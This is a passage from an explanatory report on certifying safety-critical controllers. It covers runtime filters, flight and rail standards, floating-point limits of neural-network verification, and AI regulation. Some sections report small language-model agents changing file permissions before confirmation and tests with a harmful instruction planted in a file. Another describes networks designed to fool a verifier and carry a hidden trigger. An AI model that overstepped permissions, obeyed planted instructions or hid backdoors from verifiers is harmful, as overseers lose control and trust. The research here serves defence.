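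The filter that relied on the estimates treated outcomes missing from the logs as impossible, so it certified zero risk while allowing the worst-case policy to cause harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter assumed that a pair without enough data could lead to any of its listed outcomes, and blocked the pair if any of those outcomes could lead to harm. The logs therefore need to cover normal operation but don't need to include accidents.

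They then ran seven controllers behind this filter: the competent scripted agent and three small language models, each with two settings. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 runs had an unsafe outcome, including those in which the testers had planted a harmful instruction in a file. By the 3/n rule, these runs alone show with 95% confidence that the controllers' average rate of unsafe outcomes is at most 0.29%. That bound applies only to these controllers and this mix of tests, while the certificate also covers untested policies.

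### The cost of blocked actions

On the grid, the filter forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs. If Baheri and Wei could have used every logged outcome, it would have forbidden only 25.5%. Fixing the budget in advance makes the statistics valid, but it discards most of the evidence about frequently used actions, so the filter blocks more. As more logs allow a filter to block less, the true risk can rise. The average true risk rose from 0.002 with 2,500 runs to 0.008 with 12,000, still well below the target.

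However, the share of forbidden pairs is a poor measure of lost performance. The competent agent on the grid walked around the unsafe block and never proposed a forbidden move. In the file system, even the filter that forbade 80.2% of pairs let the competent agent succeed in 99% of runs, because that agent needed only actions that were common in the logs. An agent with a different task could find most of its options blocked.

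For weaker agents, the filter's effect depends partly on what happens after a refusal. The filter prompted the language models to choose again and halted the task only at the fourth refusal in a row. At its less random setting, the medium-sized model succeeded in 38.7% of runs with the filter and 3.3% without it. This model tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation, but after a refusal it often went back for the confirmation. At the same setting, the smallest model always began with a forbidden action and never completed the task, with or without the filter.

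### When the facts or the fallback are inadequate

Baheri and Wei's guarantee assumes that the yes-or-no facts contain everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. They tested this by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous one once the current state and action were known. With the original facts, they found no such dependence in either environment. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, they found dependence in four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data.

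Such a test can refute the assumption but never prove it, because it covers only logged actions and the kinds of dependence someone thought to look for. Small violations can also matter. If the history can shift the next-state probabilities by a total distance of up to η, the certified risk over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. In the ten-step file system task, an η of 0.01 could add five percentage points, which equals the entire risk target. A shift of 0.01 would be very hard to detect, because randomly shuffling the histories produced apparent differences of up to about 0.20.

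The assumption that halting is safe can fail too. For example, an agent that has taken a hospital database offline for an update should not simply stop. An engineer would have to add the interrupted update to the list of unsafe conditions, or give the agent a fallback that brings the database back online.

### A supervisor for a robot arm

Robots that learn movements from human demonstrations often have no guarantee of avoiding obstacles. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for such robots that uses a table computed before the task begins. The table lists every combination of hand position and velocity from which the arm can reach its goal without a collision, despite bounded disturbances. For each combination, it also lists the accelerations that keep this possible. Ten times a second, the supervisor predicts where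 the learned movement could take the hand. If every possible result is in the table, the movement continues. Otherwise, the supervisor picks a listed acceleration that keeps the hand close to the learned path.

In 300 simulated trials, the supervised arm had no collisions and completed 95.7% of its tasks. A filter based on barrier functions had collisions in 18% of trials and completed 65.7% of its tasks. The barrier filter could relax its constraints when no command satisfied them, so it lacked a guaranteed fallback, and the comparison does not show that barrier functions are unsafe in general. Only 217 of the trials included obstacles, so by the 3/n rule, the supervised arm's absence of collisions supports an upper bound of about 1.4% on its collision risk in such trials.

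The supervised arm sometimes exceeded its joint limits because the table describes only the movement of the hand. For moving obstacles, a second version recomputes the safe accelerations while the robot works. If that computation finds no solution, the robot may carry out the learned movement unchecked, so this version does not always meet the fallback condition.

### Fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters is a runtime filter in which the pilot acts as the unverified policy. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below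 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. That count dates from when just over 600 F-16s carried the system, so the total is probably higher now. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves are strong evidence that the filter works, but they don't give a failure rate because the count leaves out any crashes the filter failed to prevent.

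Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an unnecessary intervention could ruin a mission or cause an accident. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The US Navy has developed a similar system for its older F/A-18 fighters. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that test pilots devoted 16 of 64 flights to checking for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries. The older F/A-18s have manual throttles, so the filter can steer but cannot add power, which limits the recoveries it can make. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its newer F/A-18s.

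A filter can also fail along with the aircraft it protects. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the investigation, an F-16 that crashed in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within another 30 seconds, it had lost several essential systems, including its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS.

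## What every certificate takes for granted

A proof that a filter always recovers an aircraft in time does not help once the filter has lost electrical power, as in the F-16 crash in South Korea. The proof may still be correct, because it assumes that the filter is running. Every certificate similarly assumes, without proving, that the real system belongs to the uncertainty set, that the specification covers the harms that matter, and that the software computes what the mathematics describes. People can also believe that a certificate guarantees more than the property it establishes.

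### Dynamics outside the set

In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4. The engineers had left one conversion of a number to a smaller format unprotected, because their analysis had correctly shown that Ariane 4's horizontal speed could not make that number too large. Ariane 5 flew a different path and gained horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed and the navigation units shut down.

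The most direct remedy is to widen the uncertainty set, but this reduces performance. If the set for the car in the earlier example also includes ice, the car needs a gap of 77 m instead of 50 m at 72 km/h, or it must slow down to about 57 km/h to stop within 50 m. If the set included total brake failure, no speed above zero could be certified.

Engineers can instead keep the narrow set and check its assumptions during operation. They could certify the car at 72 km/h for dry roads and at 57 km/h for ice, and use a monitor to select the limit. The monitor must detect ice early enough for the car to slow down. If it estimates grip only from how well the car slows under full braking, it detects the ice 50 m from the obstacle, but the car needs 77 m to stop. It must therefore use earlier evidence, such as the road temperature or slight wheel slip in normal driving.

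Probabilities are harder to monitor than physical limits. Suppose a certificate assumes that the drone meets a strong gust in at most 2% of cells. A single gust is consistent with that rate, so the operator sets the alarm to go off at 12 gusts in 250 cells. At a rate of 2%, this would happen only about 0.5% of the time. But if the true rate rises to 5%, the alarm fails to go off in about 40% of sets of 250 cells. Waiting for more data makes detection more reliable, but the drone flies without a valid certificate in the meantime.

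A monitor also checks only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The requirements for Ariane 5's navigation units did not include the rocket's trajectory, so nobody compared it with the limit set for Ariane 4.

### Specifications that miss the harm

In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Spoilers and reverse thrust help an aircraft stop but are dangerous in the air, so the designers wanted them to work only on the ground. The software inferred this from indirect signs. It allowed the spoilers to deploy if both main landing gear legs carried weight or the wheels were turning fast, and reverse thrust only once both legs were compressed. The aircraft touched down on one leg, its wheels aquaplaned, and the other leg touched the runway about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, even though the software had met its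 specification.

The stand-ins are cruder for neural networks that process images. An engineer may want a guarantee that a car's camera system recognises every pedestrian, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that specifications therefore usually cover small regions around the training images. A photo of a pedestrian from an unusual angle may lie outside all of these regions, in which case the proof does not apply to it.

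Writing down the specification can introduce further errors. In the standard format for verification queries, a one-line robustness property for small images takes a couple of thousand lines. Whoever writes it also has to state the opposite of what they want to prove, because the verifier searches for violations. A mistake in either step can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

No proof can show that a specification includes every harm, but engineers can look for omissions by validating it, which means checking that it matches what people need. They can test the specification against past accidents, which should count as violations, and against normal operation, which should not. They can also test it on controllers that nobody would accept. For example, a delivery drone that never takes off satisfies every rule about what must not happen, so a useful specification also has to require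 deliveries.

Hazard analysis starts from the possible losses and works back to the decisions that could cause them. In STPA, a method developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, analysts ask of each command what could happen if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For the A320, asking what happens if reverse thrust comes too late could lead analysts towards the Warsaw accident. For the parcel drone, they could ask the same questions about releasing the parcel and find that it could fall on a road, which the specification in the first section did not forbid.

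Pilots, operators and engineers who did not write the specification can review it and catch assumptions its writers no longer notice. It needs another review whenever the system's use changes or an accident reveals a harm the specification omitted.

### Rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. In the common 64-bit format, adding 2,020 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 2,020 gives the correct answer, 2,020. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different computers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), a study of tools that analyse the network's actual code, gives the example of SoftSign, a standard building block. In exact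 arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such errors can invalidate a proof. They used a *complete* verifier, which is meant to either prove a property or find a violation. The verifier had certified that no small change to certain pictures would alter the network's answer. They ran the networks with five standard implementations and found a small change that did alter the answer in 82 of the 320 combinations of picture and implementation. The count ranged from 8 out of 64 for one implementation to 32 out of 64 for another.

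Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline pictures, so 82 out of 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary ones. A more conservative verifier certified 29 of the 32 original pictures of digits but none of the borderline versions. However, Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary safety margin is not a proof. They recommend verifiers that round conservatively at every step, or networks restricted to numbers spaced coarsely enough to eliminate rounding error. They also want verifier developers to state which implementations their results cover.

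The problem is worse if an untrusted supplier provides the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks to mislead the same verifier. They tried 8,500 settings with each of three optimisation programs, and the verifier wrongly declared the network robust every time. They also showed that someone could add a hidden trigger for arbitrary behaviour to an ordinary network without changing its verification results. Very small changes to the network's weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

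A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes exactly and whose code is formally verified. On three normally trained networks, he found no false certificates for ordinary test pictures at the usual limits on how much a picture may change. He then altered the networks' weights in a way that left their accuracy almost unchanged, for example 98.33% instead of 98.40% on handwritten digits. With the altered weights, the certifier issued at least 24 false certificates for one network, 204 for another and 370 for the third, which was 7.9% of the third network's certificates.

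The certifier compares the score of the winning class with that of each rival. Let m be the winner's lead, ε the largest permitted change to the picture, and L a bound on how much the lead can shrink per unit of change. In exact arithmetic, the answer is safe if m > Lε. Murray adds a bound E on the rounding error for every picture within the permitted range, so the condition becomes

**m > Lε + E.**

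The new check rejected all the false certificates he had found. It also rejects some valid ones, because E has to cover the worst possible rounding. Using a more precise calculation to measure the network's rounding errors before deployment gives a smaller E. The table shows the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and the check certifies.

| Pictures | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
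|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. With 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding doesn't reduce the number of pictures certified, but with 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies none. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program he ran in the tests is unverified.

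Most leading verifiers still assume exact arithmetic. Murray's list includes CORA, which was used to analyse the collision avoidance networks in the 2026 competition. The deployed program can also differ from the verified network in larger ways. Developers convert a network to a standard file format for verification, but the software that runs it may merge layers or switch algorithms to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between versions of a whole image recognition system, including the camera and image processing. Tools that analyse the deployed code directly would avoid this mismatch, but most networks are too large for them to handle easily.

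### Faults in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and may contain ordinary bugs. According to *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), these bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answers to many standard test problems. If one verifier reports that a network is safe and no other finds a violation, the verdict may be correct or the violation may be hard to find. The paper therefore proposes test problems with known but hidden violations.

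Proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible. Some verifiers instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Take the tiny network from the collision avoidance section, which computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. To prove that its output never exceeds 1.5, assume that it does and split the inputs into two cases:

1. If x is at most 1, the output is x. So x would have to be above 1.5 and at most 1, and adding these two inequalities gives 1 > 1.5.
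2. If x is at least 1, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1, which again gives 1 > 1.5.

Both cases are impossible, so the property holds. The proof for a real network may contain very many cases, each with a list of factors by which to multiply the equations and inequalities before adding them. Finding the cases and factors can take a long search, but checking them needs only simple arithmetic.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a mathematical core proved correct. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, it took an average of 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the verifier's built-in checker, which uses rounded arithmetic. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster system that writes its proofs in a standard format so an independent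 program can check them. More than 99% of its proofs passed. The system gave one wrong "safe" verdict in the tests, and the proof for that verdict marked the steps that might have caused the error.

These proofs do not cover the first stage, in which the verifier simplifies the network and property and turns them into equations. They also describe the network in exact arithmetic, so a proof can pass every check and still be wrong about the network as it runs, with rounding. A careful developer therefore needs both proof checking, to protect against bugs in the verifier's search, and a bound like Murray's, to protect against rounding in the network.

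Few verifiers produce proofs so far, according to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which tries to make the proofs smaller because their size limits their use. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet have checkable proofs. Proofs are easier to provide for finite models, since a table of risks can itself serve as the proof.

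### Claims that go beyond the proof

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "stop sign" and provides a certificate that no change to the picture smaller than r can alter that label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a user cannot conclude from the certificate that the picture really shows a stop sign or that nobody has tampered with it.

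A certificate of this kind shows only that the classifier gives the same answer for all pictures close to the one it was given. A classifier that gives every picture the same answer would be certified on all of them. An attacker who changes a picture enough can also move it so far into the wrong class that the altered picture is certified.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures the change. Most certificates limit the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. For a picture with 784 pixels and brightness values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 allows a single pixel to change by 0.3 if no others change. If all pixels change equally, each can change by only 0.3/√784, or about 0.011, which is less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing every pixel by 3 steps would be hard to see, but the certificate doesn't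 cover it. It may not cover rotating or shifting the picture either.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to the certificates. They also fear that users who believe in a guarantee will neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater".

Certificates are mathematically correct, but a user can learn more from them when there is a known limit on what an attacker can do. Suppose nobody can change a picture by more than ε, and the picture that arrives is certified for changes of up to ε. The original picture must then lie within the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer, and the attack cannot have caused any error in that answer.

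Certificates are also informative when the correct labels are known. If a network correctly classifies 95% of a set of pictures and has certificates for those answers, no attack within the limit can reduce its accuracy on the set below 95%. Murray's table reports this share of pictures that are both classified correctly and certified. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score only 10% with ten equally common classes, so its useless certificates cannot inflate the table's figures.

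Whether a certificate provides security therefore depends largely on whether the limit on the attacker is believable. The limit may be believable for noise in a sensor with known physical tolerances. But someone who can edit the image file or put a sticker on the sign has no reason to stay within ε, so Cullen and colleagues' warning is justified in those cases.

They support their claim that certificates make users complacent mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, and not with evidence from people who use certified models. To the objection that partial protection is better than none, they reply that calling it a "guarantee" can discourage further precautions. That risk justifies describing certificates more carefully, but it is a weak reason not to compute them, because a defence without a certificate can also give wrong answers and miss unfamiliar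 kinds of attack, and it has no proved bound even for small changes.

The same mistake is possible in aircraft collision avoidance, if someone reads an open-loop proof as a guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart.

### Questions for the reader of a certificate

The answers to these questions should be in the certificate or in the documents that come with it:

- Which models are in the uncertainty set, and what evidence is there that the real system is one of them?
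- What could take the system outside the set, and would anyone or anything detect this early enough to act?
- Which harms does the specification rule out and for how long, and who apart from its authors has reviewed it?
- Which starting states and inputs does the proof cover, and how much of the system's actual use falls within that range?
- Does the proof apply to the software version, number format and hardware in use, or to an idealised version of them?
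- Has an independent program checked the proof, and which steps did that check leave out?
- Does the proof cover one decision, one mission or the system's whole time in service, and does anyone claim more for it than that?

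## Which settings demand verified guarantees

Producing a certificate that covers all these questions takes a lot of skilled work, and most software does not need one. When a shop's program recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores the recommendation and the developers learn from the mistake. In other settings, mistakes are too harmful for developers to rely on learning from them.

### Where testing is not enough

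Some harm is irreversible. For example, nobody can remove insulin from the body once a pump has delivered it, so a fault in the pump's controller may injure the patient before anyone notices. The tolerated failure rate may also be so low that no test programme could confirm it, as with the one failure in a billion hours discussed earlier.

Conditions can change after a system is tested, or an opponent can choose them. In 2017, attackers who had broken into a Saudi petrochemical plant planted malware, later named Triton, in its emergency shutdown controllers. Years of reliable operation are little evidence of how such a system copes with people trying to disable it.

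A person can often make up for unreliable software if there is time. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds before two aircraft collide, it is too late to discuss what to do. Nuclear plant designers commonly assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes of an accident, so the automatic systems have to cope alone.

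These features make a proof valuable, but engineers can produce one only if they can put believable bounds on the dynamics. A train moves along a track and its braking performance is well known, so they can calculate everywhere it might be in ten seconds. A child's movements on a pavement are much harder to bound. Designers can sometimes change the setting instead. Platform doors keep passengers off the track on many driverless metro lines, so a proof about the trains does not have to predict what passengers will do.

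### Aviation

European and American regulators require that any system failure likely to destroy an airliner be extremely improbable. They interpret this as an average probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour, and they do not allow any single fault to cause such a failure. The figure comes from a rough calculation:

1. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. If new designs are to do no worse, system failures may cause one accident in ten million hours.
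2. The regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it.
3. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion per hour.

Engineers can calculate a hardware system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Two copies of a program share their faults, so multiplying their failure rates in this way is not valid. Regulators therefore ask for a level of assurance, meaning a prescribed amount of care in development and checking, rather than a software failure rate.

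Manufacturers normally follow a standard called DO-178C. Software whose failure could destroy the aircraft is Level A and must meet 71 objectives for planning, reviews, testing and records. Software that can cause only minor problems is Level D and must meet 26. One Level A objective is that tests show every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are turning fast. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome.

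The DO-333 supplement allows manufacturers to meet some of the objectives with proofs instead of reviews or tests. They must justify that the method is sound and still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus replaced part of the unit testing of its most critical A380 software with proofs before the supplement existed. Aviation therefore accepts proofs but does not require them, and the committees that standardised ACAS X judged it by simulations.

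Nobody can derive a rate of one in a billion from 71 objectives. Confidence in the approach rests on the good record of software developed this way and on assigning the right level. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to counter it quickly. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each of two flights triggered the function repeatedly, and 346 people died in the crashes. The software did what its specification required, so proving that the code met its specification would not have prevented either crash.

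### Industrial plants and railways

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level's failure target depends on whether the system acts rarely, like a valve that shuts off a tank before it overflows, or continuously, like a speed controller. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the least strict rate in each range of the second column.

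| Level | Failures when called on | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Clean trials needed for rare use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |

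Testing can support a SIL 3 claim for a shutdown system that rarely acts, because a test rig could put it through 3,000 realistic emergencies. A continuous SIL 4 function would need 300 million hours without a failure. Testing may therefore be enough to support a given level in one plant but far from enough to support the same level in another.

As in aviation, engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. It recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and "highly recommends" it at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain what replaces it.

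Railway standards go a little further. EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, recommended formal proof at the two lower levels and highly recommended it at the two upper ones, but it also accepted combinations of techniques that didn't include proof. Railways are well suited to proof because much of the logic is finite (a signal may not turn green while another train occupies the section) and a stopped train is usually safe.

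The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, is the best-known example. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers refine a mathematical specification into a program and prove each step correct. The developers proved about 27,800 statements for some 86,000 lines of code and dropped unit testing. They reported finding no faults in the proved software during later tests or the first period of operation.

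The European Train Control System uses a guaranteed deceleration, much like the 5 m/s² in the earlier car example, to calculate when a train must brake. The railway can choose the confidence level for that deceleration, from 50% up to 99.9999999%. A higher level makes trains brake earlier, so fewer can use the line.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators distrust claims that software has a very low failure rate. A group of mainly European regulators agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept a reliability figure as the only evidence for a digital system. If a plant needs a failure rate below one in 10,000, its designers usually add a second protection system that works differently. Britain's Sizewell B backs up its computerised protection system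 with one that uses no software.

The international standard for the most critical nuclear software, IEC 60880, allows formal methods without requiring them, but regulators have asked for something close to proof in individual cases. Around 1990, Canada's regulator held up the licensing of the Darlington plant until engineers had checked the code of its two computerised shutdown systems against mathematical specifications. This was feasible because a shutdown system makes a simple decision, in which it compares measurements such as pressure and neutron flux with limits and drops the shutdown rods if too many are out of range.

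### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, sets no failure rate. It divides software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, and manufacturers must assume when classifying it that the software will fail. The highest class requires the most documentation and checking. Manufacturers may use proofs, but few rules give them a reason to.

Automated insulin delivery has almost all the features that make testing insufficient. A controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the pump, often while the patient is asleep. The US Food and Drug Administration sets numerical accuracy limits for the sensors used in these systems, but no comparable limits for the dosing software. For sensor readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a clinical study must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the true value.

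Since 2008, the FDA has accepted tests on a simulator with 300 virtual patients in place of animal trials. If these were a random sample of real patients, success with all 300 would support the same bound of about 1.5% that the 300 sampled days gave in the section on data. But the virtual patients come from a model of human metabolism, so the bound would apply only to patients generated by that model.

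A proof would need limits on how strongly a patient responds to insulin, and that response changes with exercise, illness and meals. Wide limits make the controller so cautious that it gives too little insulin, which also causes harm. Stopping the pump is a good fallback when glucose is falling, but after some hours without insulin a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill. The fallback condition is therefore harder to meet for an insulin pump than for a train.

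### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a car's electronics. The highest of its four levels, ASIL D, has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes methods. It recommends formal verification at the two highest levels, but less strongly than several kinds of review and testing.

A camera system can also cause a crash without malfunctioning, for example by mistaking a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Under it, manufacturers look for known and unknown hazardous situations and set their own targets for how much risk may remain. They can use any suitable mix of analysis, simulation and road tests.

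The United Nations regulation on lane keeping contains a specification that engineers could use in a proof. Once another car's sideways movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the stopping-distance formula from the earlier example, divided by v, with a braking strength of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car must avoid the collision if the gap is more than about 12 m. Approval nevertheless depends on track tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work.

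| Setting | Main rule for software | Numerical target | Role of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | DO-178C, DO-333 | 1 in a billion per flight hour, not applied to software | Credited in place of some reviews and tests |
| Industrial plants | IEC 61508 | By SIL, for hardware | Highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| Railways | EN 50128, now EN 50716 | By SIL, for hardware | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 (EN 50128) |
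| Nuclear plants | IEC 60880 and national rules | Differs by country | Allowed, sometimes demanded |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | None | Allowed |
| Cars | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | 1 in 100 million hours for ASIL D hardware | Recommended at the two highest levels |

None of these rules requires a mathematical proof for every critical system. One good reason is that a rule must cover products whose requirements nobody can write as formulas. Computer security, where evaluators have to assume an opponent, is an exception. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, has seven levels, and the highest requires a formal specification with proofs that the design matches it.

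### New rules for machine learning

DO-178C relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data, and its individual weights cannot be traced to requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published by the US Department of Transportation, acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

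The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on artificial intelligence, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data and either assist people or work with them. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March. EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

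In a paper for an aviation conference that same week, EASA (2026) asked for evidence in proportion to the risk. Its list of evidence for AI assurance includes robustness testing, representative data and monitoring in service, but does not mention proof. The paper also proposes that a software tool may not need approval if something else fully and independently checks its output, which is the same idea behind runtime filters and proof checkers.

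Proof may have a role in the industry standard meant to support such rules, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In a March 2025 video from EUROCAE (2025), the European standards body involved, committee members discussed using formal methods in the standard. The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of EUROCAE's project page gave December 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

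The same page lists a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. An agreed route to approval will therefore take longer for controllers trained this way. EASA has begun to consider them in a discussion paper, which it opened for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The paper also covers operations with no person present.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a standard on formal methods for neural networks. It describes how to state and check properties such as how far an input can change before the output changes, or which states a system controlled by the network can reach. It is a guide for people who have decided to use formal methods. It does not require anyone to use them, and it sets no minimum size for a certified region.

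The European Union's AI Act has legal force. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It gives no failure rate and does not ask for proof. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay and postpones the requirements:

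- They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components of critical infrastructure.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 15 will not directly bind every setting in this section. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to aircraft, trains and cars, and the same regulation moved machinery into this group. The bodies that write aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. An insulin controller that uses machine learning is likely to fall under Article 15 directly.

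### Driverless cars

Driverless cars already carry passengers without a proof that they are safe. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires no advance approval of the driving software, although some states require permits. The federal regulator can investigate and order recalls. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of one death in ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it.

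Waymo decides whether each software release is ready through a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Waymo (2026) refers readers to its acceptance criteria, then compares crash rates in service with those of human drivers. The figures below run to June 2026, except those in the last row, which come from the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study described earlier, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

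| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| IIHS study, 2021 to 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The published reductions imply three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can strongly affect such a small count, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is only about nine. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

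Statistics work for self-driving cars because a fleet's safety record can be compared with that of human drivers. At 25 miles per hour, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, or some 270 times the rate that aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure. Crash records also reflect the effects of everything a proof would have to make assumptions about, such as dirty cameras, unexpected pedestrian behavior and mistakes in the specification.

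Waiting for a proof could itself lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled the introduction of driverless cars in the United States. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

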